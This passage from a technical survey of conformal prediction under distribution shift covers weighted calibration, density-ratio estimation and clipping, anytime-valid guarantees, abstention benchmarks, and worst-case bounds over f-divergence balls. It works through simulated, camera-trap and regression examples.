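The data needed for a given precision therefore grow at least in proportion to 1 + χ², which is 1.2 for the subgroup and 2 in the screening example. If Q is P restricted to a fraction 1/B of its inputs, 1 + χ² equals B, and the loss of data in rejection sampling is unavoidable. For milder shifts, the lower bound does not rule out better methods. In the subgroup case with 10,000 examples, the bound is only 0.04 percentage points, well below the 1.2-point margin. Much of that gap comes from loose constants, and some comes from T, which the weighted threshold cannot avoid when its misses fall on the inputs with the highest ratios. Whether another procedure could avoid it is an open question.

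### Importance-weighted learn-then-test and the simulations

In 2025, Almeida and colleagues proposed importance-weighted learn-then-test, a weighted version of Angelopoulos and Bates's sequence of tests, which moves from cautious thresholds to permissive ones. Each missed calibration example counts as a loss of w(x) instead of 1, so the average loss under P equals miscoverage under Q. The method uses every example, but a single loss can be as large as B, which weakens the tests when data are scarce.

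Pournaderi compared the methods on simulated data, where the task was to predict a number from five inputs. The subgroup is a thin slice of the input space where outcomes are noisiest. The table shows how much wider each method's median prediction interval was than that of the weighted method without a margin, for α = δ = 5% and 600 calibration sets. Every method except the one in the last row is proven to meet the guarantee, and all of them met it in the simulations, within simulation error.

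| Method | 2,000 examples | 5,000 examples | 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source calibration at α/B | 99% | 88% | 82% |
| Learn-then-test, Hoeffding–Bentkus test | 57% | 27% | 11% |
| Learn-then-test, empirical Bernstein test | infinite | 44% | 9% |
| Rejection sampling | 37% | 18% | 8% |
| Weighted threshold, margin based on T | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Source calibration at α minus total variation | 12% | 9% | 7% |
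| Smallest margin that worked in the simulation | 6% | 4% | 2% |

With 2,000 or 5,000 examples, the narrowest intervals with a guarantee came from calibrating on source data at 4% instead of 5%, with no other correction for the shift. This is enough because a total variation distance of 0.01 can add at most one percentage point of miscoverage. That one-point allowance doesn't shrink as the operator collects more data, so by 20,000 examples the weighted threshold gives narrower intervals. The shortcut is useless in the screening example, where the distance is 0.30. The last row shows how conservative all the provable margins are. Pournaderi found the margin in that row by tuning it on the same simulated sets, which an operator could not do.

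Rejection sampling does better when high ratios are common in the target population. In a smooth shift with B = 4.07 and T = 3.97, its intervals were 10% wider than those of the weighted method without a margin, while adding the margin based on T made the weighted method's intervals 15% wider. Rejection sampling also gave the narrowest intervals on four public datasets with large artificial shifts, after Pournaderi clipped the largest weights. It does better in these cases because it can use exact binomial probabilities on the examples it keeps, which are tighter than concentration inequalities. Under Pournaderi's approximation for small α and δ = 5%, the weighted threshold has the smaller margin when T is below about 0.45 times B.

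Knowing w(x) for every input is not enough to compute the margin based on T, because χ² and T also depend on how often each ratio occurs. An operator can bound both with unlabeled source data, but a rare subgroup requires a large sample. Pournaderi's procedure computes these bounds from half of the unlabeled sample, and half of a 10,000-point sample contains 2.5 subgroup members on average. With that sample and 5,000 calibration examples, the intervals were 36% wider than without a margin, compared with 19% for rejection sampling, which needs only B. With a million unlabeled points, they were 14.5% wider, compared with 18% for rejection sampling.

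These comparisons all come from Pournaderi's own simulations, which leave out the version of learn-then-test that Almeida and colleagues prefer. Pournaderi acknowledges using two AI models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to prepare the manuscript and takes full responsibility for the mathematics. The central proof is short enough to check by hand, and when there is no shift, the paper's first two bounds reduce to earlier results by Vovk and Duchi.

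### Recalibrating as data accumulate

All the guarantees so far are for a calibration set of fixed size. An operator who recalibrates whenever new labeled data arrive has a new chance of failure each time. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that under mild conditions the usual fixed-size margins fail at infinitely many sample sizes, with probability 1. It defines anytime-valid risk control as a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss stays at or below α at every sample size.

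Their proof also follows a fixed ideal threshold, but it uses a concentration inequality that holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. The margin shrinks in proportion to √(log log n / n), where n is the number of calibration examples so far, and they prove that no margin that shrinks faster can give the guarantee. This margin is modestly wider than one for a fixed sample size. Without a shift, for α = δ = 5% and 10,000 examples, their formula gives 0.86 percentage points, compared with 0.57 for Duchi's fixed-sample-size margin.

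Hultberg and colleagues extend the guarantee to shifts with a known density ratio, where the margin depends directly on the weights. In the version without a shift, an operator who won't use the prediction sets until the calibration data reach a certain size can fix that size in advance. The margin is then smaller from that size onward, because the method allocates less of δ to earlier sizes.

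## Camera traps and a small over-sampled region: density ratios learned from data

The methods so far assume that the density ratio w, or a bound on it, is known. In practice, an operator usually has unlabeled inputs from both populations and must estimate w from them. Estimated weights did as well as the true ones on the airfoil data, but that task had only five covariates and a ratio of the form that logistic regression assumes. Estimation is harder when the inputs are photographs, or when inputs from a tiny region of the input space become much more common after deployment.

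### Three ways to estimate the ratio

One method trains a second classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. Suppose it sees m source inputs and n target inputs, and let d(x) be the probability it gives that x came from the target sample. If d(x) is accurate, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (m/n) · d(x) / (1 − d(x)).

In the text-screening example, 1,000 messages from each population would include about 100 indirect source messages and 400 indirect target messages. An indirect message then has d = 400/500 = 0.8, and 0.8/0.2 gives the correct weight of 4. When d is close to 1, a small error in d causes a large error in the weight. If the correct probability is 0.99 and the classifier gives 0.995, the weight rises from 99 to 199. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) point out in *KMM-CP* that extreme weights tend to appear in regions that contain target inputs but little source data.

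Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), from a 2009 paper by Kanamori and co-authors, fits the ratio directly. For each candidate ratio v it computes

R(v) = (1/2m) Σ v(X_i)² − (1/n) Σ v(X̃_j),

where the X_i are source inputs and the X̃_j are target inputs, and it picks the candidate with the lowest value. The real aim is to minimize ½E_P[(v − w)²], which contains the unknown w. Expanding the square gives ½E_P[v²] − E_P[wv] plus a term that does not depend on v. By the change of measure, E_P[wv] equals E_Q[v], and the operator can estimate that from target inputs without knowing w. If v takes one value per group, the best value is the group's share of the target sample divided by its share of the source sample, so LSIF also gives indirect messages a weight of 4.

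Kernel mean matching assigns a weight w_i to each source input so that the weighted source sample resembles the target sample. It minimizes

‖ (1/m) Σ w_i φ(X_i) − (1/n) Σ φ(X̃_j) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and an average weight within a small tolerance of 1. The function φ turns an input into a long list of features, and a kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, makes the calculation possible without writing out the list. The distance inside the square is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two samples. If φ recorded only whether a message is indirect, any weights that brought indirect messages to 40% of the total would match perfectly, whatever other differences remained. The kernel therefore has to pick up every difference between the populations that affects the scores.

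### How much coverage an inaccurate ratio can cost

In 2021, Lei and Candès bounded the coverage that weighted conformal prediction loses when it uses an estimate ŵ in place of w. The argument is short if the operator fits ŵ on separate data and scales it to average 1 under P. The estimate is then the exact density ratio of some other population Q̂, and the method covers the true label with probability at least 1 − α for new examples from Q̂. Moving from Q̂ to Q changes the probability of any event by at most the total variation distance between them, which is half of E_P|ŵ − w|. Therefore

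coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − ½ · E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) quotes the bound without the factor of one half. Its version allows weights that do not average 1, and correcting their scale can double the error. For weights that do average 1, the derivation above justifies the factor of one half.

Suppose the operator of the screening system believes that 30% of target messages are indirect, but the true share is 40%. The estimated weights are 0.778 for plain messages and 3 for indirect ones. Their mean absolute error is 0.9 × 0.111 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2, so at α = 10% coverage is at least 80%.

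The actual loss is usually smaller, because ratio errors reduce coverage only if they are correlated with the score. For a fixed threshold, let M(x) be the probability that the true label of input x scores above it. The miss rate is E_P[ŵM] under the operator's weights, but the true rate is E_P[wM]. The difference, E_P[(ŵ − w)M], is the covariance between the ratio error and M, because ŵ − w averages zero under P.

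In the earlier calibration set, 60 of 900 plain messages and 40 of 100 indirect ones scored above 0.8, so the miss rates were 6.7% and 40%. With the wrong mix, the operator would calculate an overall miss rate of 16.7% at that threshold instead of the true 20%. The error is 3.3 percentage points, a third of the 10-point bound. If both kinds of message had the same miss rate, the wrong mix would cause no error. The error would reach 10 points only if the prediction sets missed every indirect message and no plain ones.

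Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, derives the same condition for large samples when the ratio model has a fixed number of parameters. An error in a parameter affects coverage only to the extent that the change it causes in the ratio is correlated with the score.

Coverage can vary less with an estimated ratio than with the true one if the operator includes the calibration inputs in the estimate. For example, the operator may know that 40% of target messages are indirect and have a calibration set of 1,000 messages that happens to contain 120 indirect ones instead of 100. With the true weight of 4, indirect messages would hold 45% of the total weight. Weights computed from the calibration set itself are 0.4/0.12 = 3.33 for indirect messages and 0.6/0.88 = 0.68 for plain ones, which makes the indirect share exactly 40%. However, Pournaderi's result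 is a limit for large samples, and the Lei–Candès argument requires separate data.

The correlation between ratio and score also makes the effective sample size a less reliable guide to precision. Pournaderi compares three shifts with the same effective sample size, about 44% of the calibration set. At 90% coverage and 1,000 calibration examples, his variances give a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points when the high ratios fall on high scores, 1.4 when ratio and score are unrelated, and 1.1 when the high ratios fall on low scores.

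### Group weights and doubly robust estimates

Bhattacharyya and Barber's group-weighted conformal prediction (2024) assumes that the source and target populations consist of the same groups in different proportions. The operator then needs only each group's share of the two populations, as in the screening example. These shares are much easier to estimate than a ratio over all possible texts, but the inputs and labels within each group must keep the same distribution. The switch to new euphemisms described earlier would violate that assumption.

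Doubly robust methods combine the estimated ratio with a second model, which predicts from an input how likely its true label is to score above the threshold. Call this prediction M̂(x). The operator averages M̂ over the unlabeled target inputs and then adds a correction from the labeled source data, the average of ŵ(X) times the difference between the actual outcome (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) and M̂(X). In a large sample, the error of this estimate is

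E_P[(ŵ − w)(M − M̂)].

The error is zero if either the ratio or the prediction model is correct, and small if both are roughly right. Suppose the operator again uses the 30% mix, and M̂ is 8% for plain messages and 35% for indirect ones, while the true rates are 6.7% and 40%. The estimated miss rate is then 0.6 percentage points too low, compared with 3.3 points using the weights alone.

Qiu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used doubly robust methods to build prediction sets whose coverage approaches the target as the samples grow. Their guarantees hold only in this limit, which is consistent with the impossibility result from Qiu and colleagues described earlier.

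### A small region that deployment over-samples

Wang and Goel study a source population spread evenly over a cube of inputs, with a small region in one corner that has probability ρ. In the target population, a fraction 1 − θ of inputs come from the source population and the remaining θ come from the region alone. The subgroup that grew from 0.05% to 1% has the same structure. The density ratio is 1 − θ + θ/ρ inside the region and 1 − θ outside it, and the total variation distance is θ(1 − ρ). With θ = 10%, the distance stays below 10% as ρ shrinks, but the ratio inside the region grows without limit. It is 10.9 at ρ = 1% and about 100,000 at ρ = one in a million.

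Such ratios cause trouble even when the operator knows them exactly. With ρ = one in a million, 10,000 calibration examples and α = 10%, about 1% of calibration sets contain an example from the region. That example's weight is about 100,000, compared with 9,000 for all the others combined, so it has 92% of the total weight. In Wang and Goel's construction, inputs in the region have the lowest scores, so the threshold drops to that example's score and coverage falls to about 10%. (Their text puts the miscoverage at around 80%, but their bound gives 90%.) In the other 99% of calibration sets, coverage is about 91%, so the marginal guarantee still holds.

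Learning the ratio adds a second problem, because the source sample may contain no inputs from the region. With ρ = 0.1% and 500 inputs each from source and target, the target sample contains about 50 inputs from the region, but 61% of source samples contain none. LSIF minimizes an objective that rises with the ratio's values on source inputs and falls with its values on target inputs. If no source input lies in the region, a higher value there always lowers the objective. Wang and Goel consider candidate ratios that take one value inside the region and another outside, and that average 1 under P. LSIF then chooses the largest possible value inside, 1,000, which forces the value outside to 0. The correct values are 100.9 and 0.9. Half the mean absolute error is about 0.9, so at α = 10% the Lei–Candès bound guarantees almost no coverage.

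### Fitting a ratio that is already clipped

Clipping replaces density ratios above a limit B with B, so the clipped ratio is bounded by B. The usual practice is to fit the ratio first and then clip it. This does not help in the example, because clipping at B = 10 lowers the value inside the region from 1,000 to 10 but leaves the value outside at 0, so the region still holds all the weight.

Wang and Goel instead clip every candidate ratio and choose the clipped candidate with the lowest LSIF objective. With the value inside the region held at 10, the fit depends only on the value outside. The best choice for that value is the fraction of target inputs outside the region, about 450/500 = 0.9, which is correct. More generally, with unlimited data the method finds min(w, B) if the candidates include w, because squared error is smallest when each value is as close to w as the limit allows.

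The clipped ratio gives too little weight to inputs whose true ratio exceeds B. The clipping bias measures the missing weight:

Δ_B = E_P[(w − B)⁺] = 1 − E_P[min(w, B)],

where (w − B)⁺ is w − B if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second form shows how to estimate the bias without knowing w. The operator averages the fitted weights over source inputs and subtracts the result from 1. In the example, the average over a large source sample is 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.9 = 0.909, so the bias is 9.1%.

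To make up for the bias, the operator runs weighted conformal prediction at a higher coverage level,

1 − α + Δ̂_B + 3ε,

where Δ̂_B is the estimated bias and ε limits the statistical error of the fit. The mean absolute error of the ratio is at most Δ_B + ε, and the other 2ε allows for error in estimating the bias. A calibration-conditional guarantee requires 5ε instead of 3ε and a sufficiently large calibration set. Coverage can then exceed the original target by up to 2Δ_B + 12ε.

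In the example with α = 10%, clipping at 10 requires a coverage level of at least 99.1%, while clipping at 50 requires at least 95.1%. At α = 5%, clipping at 10 would require a level above 100%, so every prediction set would contain every label. A higher limit reduces the bias but gives single examples more influence. At B = 1 the bias equals the total variation distance, and the correction is the same as the earlier shortcut of calibrating on source data at α minus that distance.

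Clipping is most useful when the ratio has a long tail. In Wang and Goel's example, an input x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the ratio is 1/(2√x). The total variation distance is 25%, so ordinary conformal prediction could lose up to 25 percentage points of coverage. The chi-squared divergence is infinite, but clipping the ratio at B adds a bias of only 1/(4B), or 2.5 points at B = 10.

Without clipping, calibration is slower when the chi-squared divergence is infinite, even if the operator knows the ratio. Pournaderi proves that with m calibration examples, the error in coverage shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√m if and only if the divergence is finite, however large the largest ratio is. If the probability of a ratio above t falls roughly like t^(−1.5), then under some further conditions the error shrinks like m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many examples instead of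 four.

The very large constants in Wang and Goel's proof limit their theorem's use in practice. With B = 5 and ε = δ = 5%, the theorem requires about 2 trillion unlabeled source inputs, and 3ε alone would add 15 points to the coverage level. The theorem also assumes that the candidate ratios include the true one. If they don't, coverage can fall below the target by an amount that, as Wang and Goel note, the operator cannot estimate.

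### Clipping on synthetic data and camera-trap photographs

The experiments use far less data than the theorem requires. In the synthetic experiment, inputs have 100 features with standard normal distributions, and the shift moves the mean of the first feature by up to 2 standard deviations. Wang and Goel used 600 examples, a coverage target of 80% and 30 trials for each size of shift. At the largest shift, weighting the 600 examples by even the true density ratio would reduce the effective sample size to about 11.

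Coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell steadily as the shift grew. Weighting with an unclipped LSIF ratio largely prevented this drop, but coverage varied widely from trial to trial. Clipping the ratio at limits between 2.5 and 20 reduced the variation, most at the lowest limits, although average coverage was slightly lower at 2.5 than at 20. The candidate ratios in this experiment included the true one.

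Wang and Goel also tested the method on a more realistic shift, using the iWildCam dataset of 203,029 photographs from wildlife cameras around the world. The task is to identify which of 182 species a photograph shows. In each of 30 trials, they sampled 20 camera locations from the source data and 20 target locations that the classifier had not seen in training. They used half of the target photographs, without labels, to fit the ratio and the other half to measure coverage. The target coverage was again 80%.

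Ordinary conformal prediction covered well below 80% on average. Unclipped weighting, clipped weighting and a competing method, likelihood-ratio regularized quantile regression, all averaged close to 80%, and coverage varied least between trials with clipped weighting. But when the limit B was 40 or 80, even the clipped method's coverage fell well short of the target.

Wang and Goel attribute the shift to differences in cameras and lighting, which would make it a covariate shift. But new locations can also have different animals. A blurred shape that is usually a deer at one site may usually be an antelope at another, which would be a conditional shift. Average coverage near 80% suggests that any such effect was small in these trials, but the operator of a new camera network would need labels to confirm that it was small there too.

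A low limit can work worse than a high one. Wang and Goel used a dataset of 1,994 US communities, calibrating on those where a given racial group's share of the population was at or below the median and testing on the rest. For the shifts in Hispanic and Asian population share, clipping kept coverage close to 80%, while coverage with unclipped weights varied greatly. For the shift in Black population share, only unclipped weights and high limits avoided severe under-coverage. They suggest that their candidate ratios may have described this shift poorly.

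The data are of limited use in choosing B. In a synthetic test with 200 features, the highest limit gave the best fit on the training inputs but, with fewer than about 200 inputs, the worst estimate of the true ratio. Adding a penalty that grows with B gave better choices, but the operator then has to choose its strength.

### Declining to predict where source data are scarce

When some target inputs have almost no counterpart in the source data, no choice of weights corrects for them well. Laghuvarapu and colleagues propose to leave them out. Their method, KMM-CP, starts from kernel mean matching and proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage differs from 1 − α by at most

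c · MMD + 2η + (5 + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √n_eff.

Here c and η describe how well functions built from the kernel can approximate how the score depends on the input. The first term falls as the weighted source sample becomes more like the target population, and the last falls as the effective sample size grows. Extreme weights may reduce the first term but increase the last, so the method limits each weight. The bound shows this trade-off but is too loose to certify a deployment. At δ = 5% and an effective size of 500, the last term alone is 28 percentage points, and the operator doesn't know c or η.

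The selective version also gives each target input a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much it counts in the matching. The operator sets a minimum for the average of these numbers, such as 0.7. The method then finds the source weights and target numbers that give the best match, drops target inputs with low numbers, and repeats ordinary matching on the rest. Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that, on tasks that predict properties of molecules, KMM-CP reduced the gap between actual and intended coverage by more than 50% compared with existing methods. The selective version's coverage result applies only to the target inputs it keeps.

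Ordinary weighted conformal prediction also abstains whenever it returns an infinite set. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) measures how often this happens. It compares 12 methods for 95% prediction intervals on seven datasets. One is weighted conformal prediction with a density ratio from a logistic regression that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs.

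Each dataset has a mild and a severe version of the shift. In the mild version, source and target overlap, but the target contains more records with high values of a variable such as the age of the concrete or the air temperature. In five datasets, the severe version places every target record beyond the source range of that variable. The other two severe shifts are a new type of fault in turbofan engines and a change of season for an air-quality sensor. The coverage figures below count only finite intervals.

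| Dataset | Mild: effective sample size | Mild: infinite intervals | Mild: coverage | Severe: effective sample size | Severe: infinite intervals | Severe: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Building energy | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | none finite |
| Power plant output | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht resistance | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | none finite |
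| Naval turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | none finite |
| Turbofan engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under the mild shifts, infinite intervals were common only where the effective sample size was below 40. Inaccurate ratios did not cause them, since on the six datasets with a known formula for the true ratio, exact weights gave infinite intervals for 28% of test points and estimated weights for 26%, with about the same coverage. On those datasets, the same method covered 91% on average and 83% in the worst subgroup without weights, and 95% and 92% with weights, but the weighted figures exclude points with infinite intervals.

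Under the severe shifts, the intervals from the 11 methods that always return a finite interval contained the true value for between 40% and 75% of points on average. Weighted conformal prediction returned infinite intervals for 98% of points on the five datasets without overlap. Infinite intervals are correct here because the source data contain no information about errors in the new range. But the method's few finite intervals were not reliable. On the concrete data it returned about eight per run, and only 67% of them contained the true value.

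The effective sample size did not reveal the missing overlap. It was 86 for the naval turbine, where every interval was infinite, and only 38 for concrete under the mild shift, where most intervals were finite. The formula uses only the weights of calibration inputs, so it does not account for target inputs unlike any of them. An operator who also looks at the weights of the target inputs would see the problem.

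### What unlabeled inputs can check

The methods differ in what they need to know about the ratio, and unlabeled inputs can test only part of it.

| Method | What it needs | What unlabeled inputs can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio from a classifier or LSIF | Candidate ratios that include w or come close to it | Whether the weighted source inputs still look different from target inputs | Whether a rare region with a very high ratio is missing from the source sample |
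| Clipped LSIF | Candidates that include w, and a clipping bias well below α | The size of the bias, if the candidates include w | How far the candidates are from w |
| Kernel mean matching | Bounded weights that make the samples match, and a kernel suited to the scores | How closely the chosen features match | Whether those features capture everything that affects the scores |
| Group weights | The share of each group in both populations | The shares, and whether inputs within a group look the same | Whether labels within a group follow the same pattern |
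| Doubly robust estimate | A ratio or a score model that becomes accurate as data grow | The fit of the ratio, as in the first row | The accuracy of the score model on target inputs |

All five also require a pure covariate shift, which no one can confirm from unlabeled inputs. For example, at most 1.6% of the air-quality sensor's winter readings lie outside the range of the earlier ones on any single feature, but Lawal and colleagues note that winter conditions and sensor aging change the relationship between the readings and the true carbon monoxide level. The method gave finite intervals for 32% of the winter readings. Those intervals covered 95% of the true values, but no theorem guaranteed this.

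The operator can test the assumption with a small labeled sample from the target population. Pournaderi's diagnostic compares the score distribution of the weighted calibration examples with that of the labeled target examples. If the shift is a pure covariate shift and the ratio is correct, the two distributions differ only by sampling noise. The test statistic is √(mn/(m+n)) times the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, where m and n are now the numbers of calibration and labeled target examples. The operator rejects the assumption if the statistic exceeds a threshold set by a bootstrap, which simulates the sampling noise by randomly reweighting the data.

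In the earlier example, errors on indirect messages became more common, and the true error rate was 20.3% instead of the estimated 2.5%. If the score is one minus the probability of the true label, the classifier errs when the score is above 0.5, so the two distributions differ by about 18 percentage points at that score. With 100 labeled target messages and a very large calibration set, the test rejects the assumption at the 5% level when the gap is at least about 14 points, so it would usually detect this change.

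If the test rejects, the operator cannot tell whether the ratio or the covariate shift assumption is wrong. If it finds no difference, either could still be wrong, because the labels can change without changing the distribution of scores. Suppose a regression predicts 2 units too high for every source example and 2 units too low for every target example with the same input. The absolute errors are identical, so the test detects no difference even though the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Intervals based on absolute errors would still have the right coverage.

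## Nine regression datasets: worst-case bounds over f-divergence balls

An operator who has no unlabeled target inputs from which to learn the density ratio, or who doubts that the shift is a pure covariate shift, can still obtain a bound by assuming that Q lies within a stated distance of P. The distributions within that distance form an ambiguity set, and a bound that holds for all of them holds for Q. In *Robust Validation* (2020), Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues adapted conformal prediction to such sets and tested the method on nine regression datasets and three image benchmarks.

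Their distances are f-divergences. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of Q from P is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)].

Here w is the joint density ratio of inputs and labels, so a ball of radius ρ around P contains conditional shifts as well as covariate shifts. If Q equals P, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is 0. The three measures of shift introduced at the start are all of this kind:

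- Total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|.
- KL divergence uses f(t) = t ln t.
- Chi-squared divergence uses f(t) = (t − 1)².

All chi-squared figures below use (t − 1)². Some papers use ½(t − 1)² instead, which halves every radius. Cauchois and colleagues use both versions, and their printed worst-case formula matches the one with the ½.

### Reducing the ball to two outcomes

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but the error rate depends only on how much probability each one gives to the classifier's mistakes. Let e be the error rate under P and z the error rate under Q.

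1. Split the divergence into a part from mistakes and a part from correct answers: e · E_P[f(w) | mistake] + (1 − e) · E_P[f(w) | correct].
2. Because f is convex, the average of f(w) within each part is at least f of the average ratio (Jensen's inequality). Mistakes have probability e under P and z under Q, so their average ratio is z/e. For correct answers it is (1 − z)/(1 − e).
3. Any Q with error rate z therefore has a divergence of at least e · f(z/e) + (1 − e) · f((1 − z)/(1 − e)).
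4. One distribution attains this minimum. It multiplies the probability of every mistake by z/e and that of every correct answer by (1 − z)/(1 − e).

The worst-case error over the ball is thus the largest z for which the expression in step 3 is at most ρ. That expression is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions, and it depends on the classifier only through e.

For chi-squared, the expression simplifies to (z − e)²/(e(1 − e)), so the worst case is

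z = e + √(ρ e(1 − e)).

For total variation it is z = e + ρ, up to a maximum of 1. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the same result in terms of coverage, which falls from β to max(0, β − ρ). KL has no closed form, and the operator has to solve

z ln(z/e) + (1 − z) ln((1 − z)/(1 − e)) = ρ

numerically. The left side is 0 at z = e and rises steadily as z grows, so repeatedly halving an interval finds the answer quickly.

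Cauchois and colleagues leave total variation out of their theorem because they require f(t)/t to grow without bound. This requirement rules out any Q that puts mass where P has none, but the total variation formula holds even for such a Q. If 5% of target messages used a new cipher, the KL and chi-squared divergences would be infinite, while total variation would still give a finite limit.

### The worst case for the text-screening classifier

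The screening classifier errs on 1% of source messages and 2.5% of target messages. If the operator knows only the true size of the shift, the last column of the table gives the source coverage that a prediction set needs to cover 90% of labels in the worst case.

| Ball | Radius | Worst-case error | Source coverage needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1.0 | 10.9% | 99.2% |
| KL | 0.31 | 16.2% | 99.8% |
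| Total variation | 0.30 | 31% | impossible |

All three limits hold, but the tightest is more than four times the actual error. The worst distribution in the chi-squared ball makes every misclassified message 10.9 times as common and every correctly classified one 10% rarer. The actual shift makes indirect messages four times as common whether or not they are misclassified. The classifier gets 94.5% of them right, so only a small part of the shift involves mistakes. If the operator recorded only whether each message was classified correctly, the chi-squared divergence would be 0.023 instead of 1.0, and a ball of that radius would give a limit of exactly 2.5%, the actual error rate. But computing that divergence requires the target error rate, which is unknown.

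Knowing more about the shift lowers the limit more than changing the divergence does. An operator who also knows that no ratio exceeds 4 can multiply, as before, to bound the error at 4%. Making the classifier more accurate lowers the chi-squared limit less than proportionally, because the limit depends on the square root of e. Guaranteeing an error of at most 2.5% over this ball would require a source error of 0.06%.

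The ball protects against conditional shifts if its radius is large enough to include them. Suppose again that the classifier errs on 50% of indirect target messages, which raises the true error to 20.3%. The joint chi-squared divergence is then 7.1, and the worst-case error is 27.5%. An operator who computed the radius from unlabeled messages would still get 1.0, because the mix of plain and indirect messages is the same. The resulting limit of 10.9% would be below the true error.

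### The corrected threshold

For prediction sets, the operator solves g(β) = 1 − α for β, where g(β) is the worst-case coverage over the ball when source coverage is β. The threshold is then the β quantile of the calibration scores. Because β depends only on f, ρ and α, the operator can compute it before seeing any data. Under total variation, a solution exists only if α is at least ρ, which is why the last row of the table has no entry.

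A threshold set from n calibration scores has an average source coverage of at least nβ/(n + 1), with nβ rounded up. Cauchois and colleagues prove that g is convex, so the average worst-case coverage is at least g of the average source coverage. In the screening example, with the chi-squared ball and 1,000 calibration messages, this lower bound is 89.7% instead of 90%. A slightly higher β restores it to 90%. The loss is larger than in ordinary conformal prediction because g is steep near full coverage. At this level, each percentage point of source coverage changes worst-case coverage by about 6.4 points.

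The guarantee weakens gradually if the true divergence is larger than the chosen radius. For example, an operator who chose a chi-squared radius of 0.5 would still have a large-sample guarantee of 86.5% if the true divergence were 1.0.

### Results at a radius of 0.01

Cauchois and colleagues used nine regression datasets from the University of California, Irvine's public repository. In each of 50 trials, they split the records into thirds for training, calibration and testing, fitted a random forest, and built 95% prediction intervals from its absolute errors. They created the shift by reweighting test records in proportion to exp(a · v·x), where v is the direction in which the inputs vary most and a runs from −0.64 to 0.64. This is a pure covariate shift, like the tilt in the airfoil experiment. Ordinary conformal prediction often covered less than 95%, sometimes far less, even when a was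 close to 0.

They then set the radius to 0.01, roughly the median chi-squared divergence across all datasets and tilts. This small correction raises the source coverage level from 95% to 96.8%, or to 97.3% if the divergence is defined with the factor of ½.

Average coverage was consistently above 95% on five datasets where ordinary conformal prediction had failed. The divergences reported for these datasets all exceed the radius, so the theorem does not explain this result. They are 0.02 for delta ailerons, 0.03 for abalone, 0.04 for kinematics, 0.05 for puma and 3.65 for airfoil. At those values the theorem guarantees coverage of between 92.8% and 94.3% for the first four and only 63% for airfoil. Coverage stayed high because the tilts did not fall mainly on the largest errors. Cauchois and colleagues describe the divergences on the other four datasets as higher. Coverage still held on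 ailerons, but the method appears to have fallen short on banking and the Boston and California housing data. The radius also came from the same shifts used in the test, which an operator would not have seen in advance.

The image experiments used shifts that arose unintentionally when other researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labeled photographs, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 labels against a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet labels against a target of 90%. By the two-outcome formula, losing that much coverage requires a chi-squared divergence of more than 0.10 for CIFAR-10 and 0.11 for ImageNet, so a radius of 0.01 would have been at least ten times too small. Cauchois and colleagues instead estimated the radius from the original data,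 which consistently raised coverage without making the prediction sets much larger.

### Two ways to choose the radius

Both procedures search for parts of the validation data where the classifier already does badly, on the assumption that the deployment data could shift toward those parts.

The first procedure samples many random directions in the input space. For each direction, it considers every slab that contains at least a fraction δ of the validation data, where a slab is the set of inputs whose position along that direction lies between two limits. It finds the slab with the lowest coverage in each direction, then chooses a threshold that brings this coverage up to 1 − α in nearly all directions, such as 95% of them. It sets ρ to the radius that corresponds to this threshold. In one synthetic experiment, Cauchois and colleagues used 5,000 directions and a δ of one third. The procedure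 assumes that the target population resembles a large slab of the source population, that the sampling is likely to find the slab's direction, and that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both populations.

The second procedure looks for a single bad direction by fitting a linear regression of the nonconformity score on the inputs, using half of the validation data, to find where scores rise fastest. On the other half, it chooses a threshold that covers every large slab in that direction. This is faster, but it assumes that one direction is worst at every threshold and that a linear regression can find it. Cauchois and colleagues prove that this works when, for example, the noise in the outcome grows along one direction and the inputs are normally distributed, but they call the method a heuristic in general.

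The resulting radius can be much smaller than the distance to the shifts that the procedure considered. Suppose the operator of the screening system wants 90% coverage among indirect messages alone, which requires a threshold that covers 97% of all source messages. The chi-squared radius matching that threshold is 0.17, whereas a population made up only of indirect messages has a divergence of 9 from P. The threshold protects the operator against that population and every population within 0.17 of P, but not against every population within 9.

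Neither procedure uses target data, so neither can detect a new kind of message or a new labeling rule. A small labeled sample from Q can help estimate the radius. Without one, the operator can report how the result changes with ρ. For instance, the screening classifier's error stays below 5% for every population within a chi-squared divergence of 0.16. This is true whatever Q is, but it doesn't establish that Q is one of those populations.

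### Reweighting first and keeping the ball for the labels

A ball around the joint distribution of X and Y treats the change in inputs as unknown, even when much of it can be estimated from unlabeled target inputs. Weighted robust conformal prediction, the method in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024), instead corrects the covariate shift with density ratios and applies the ball only to the distribution of Y given X. It places no limit on the size of the covariate shift, but it assumes that the divergence between the source and target distributions of Y given X is at most ρ at every input.

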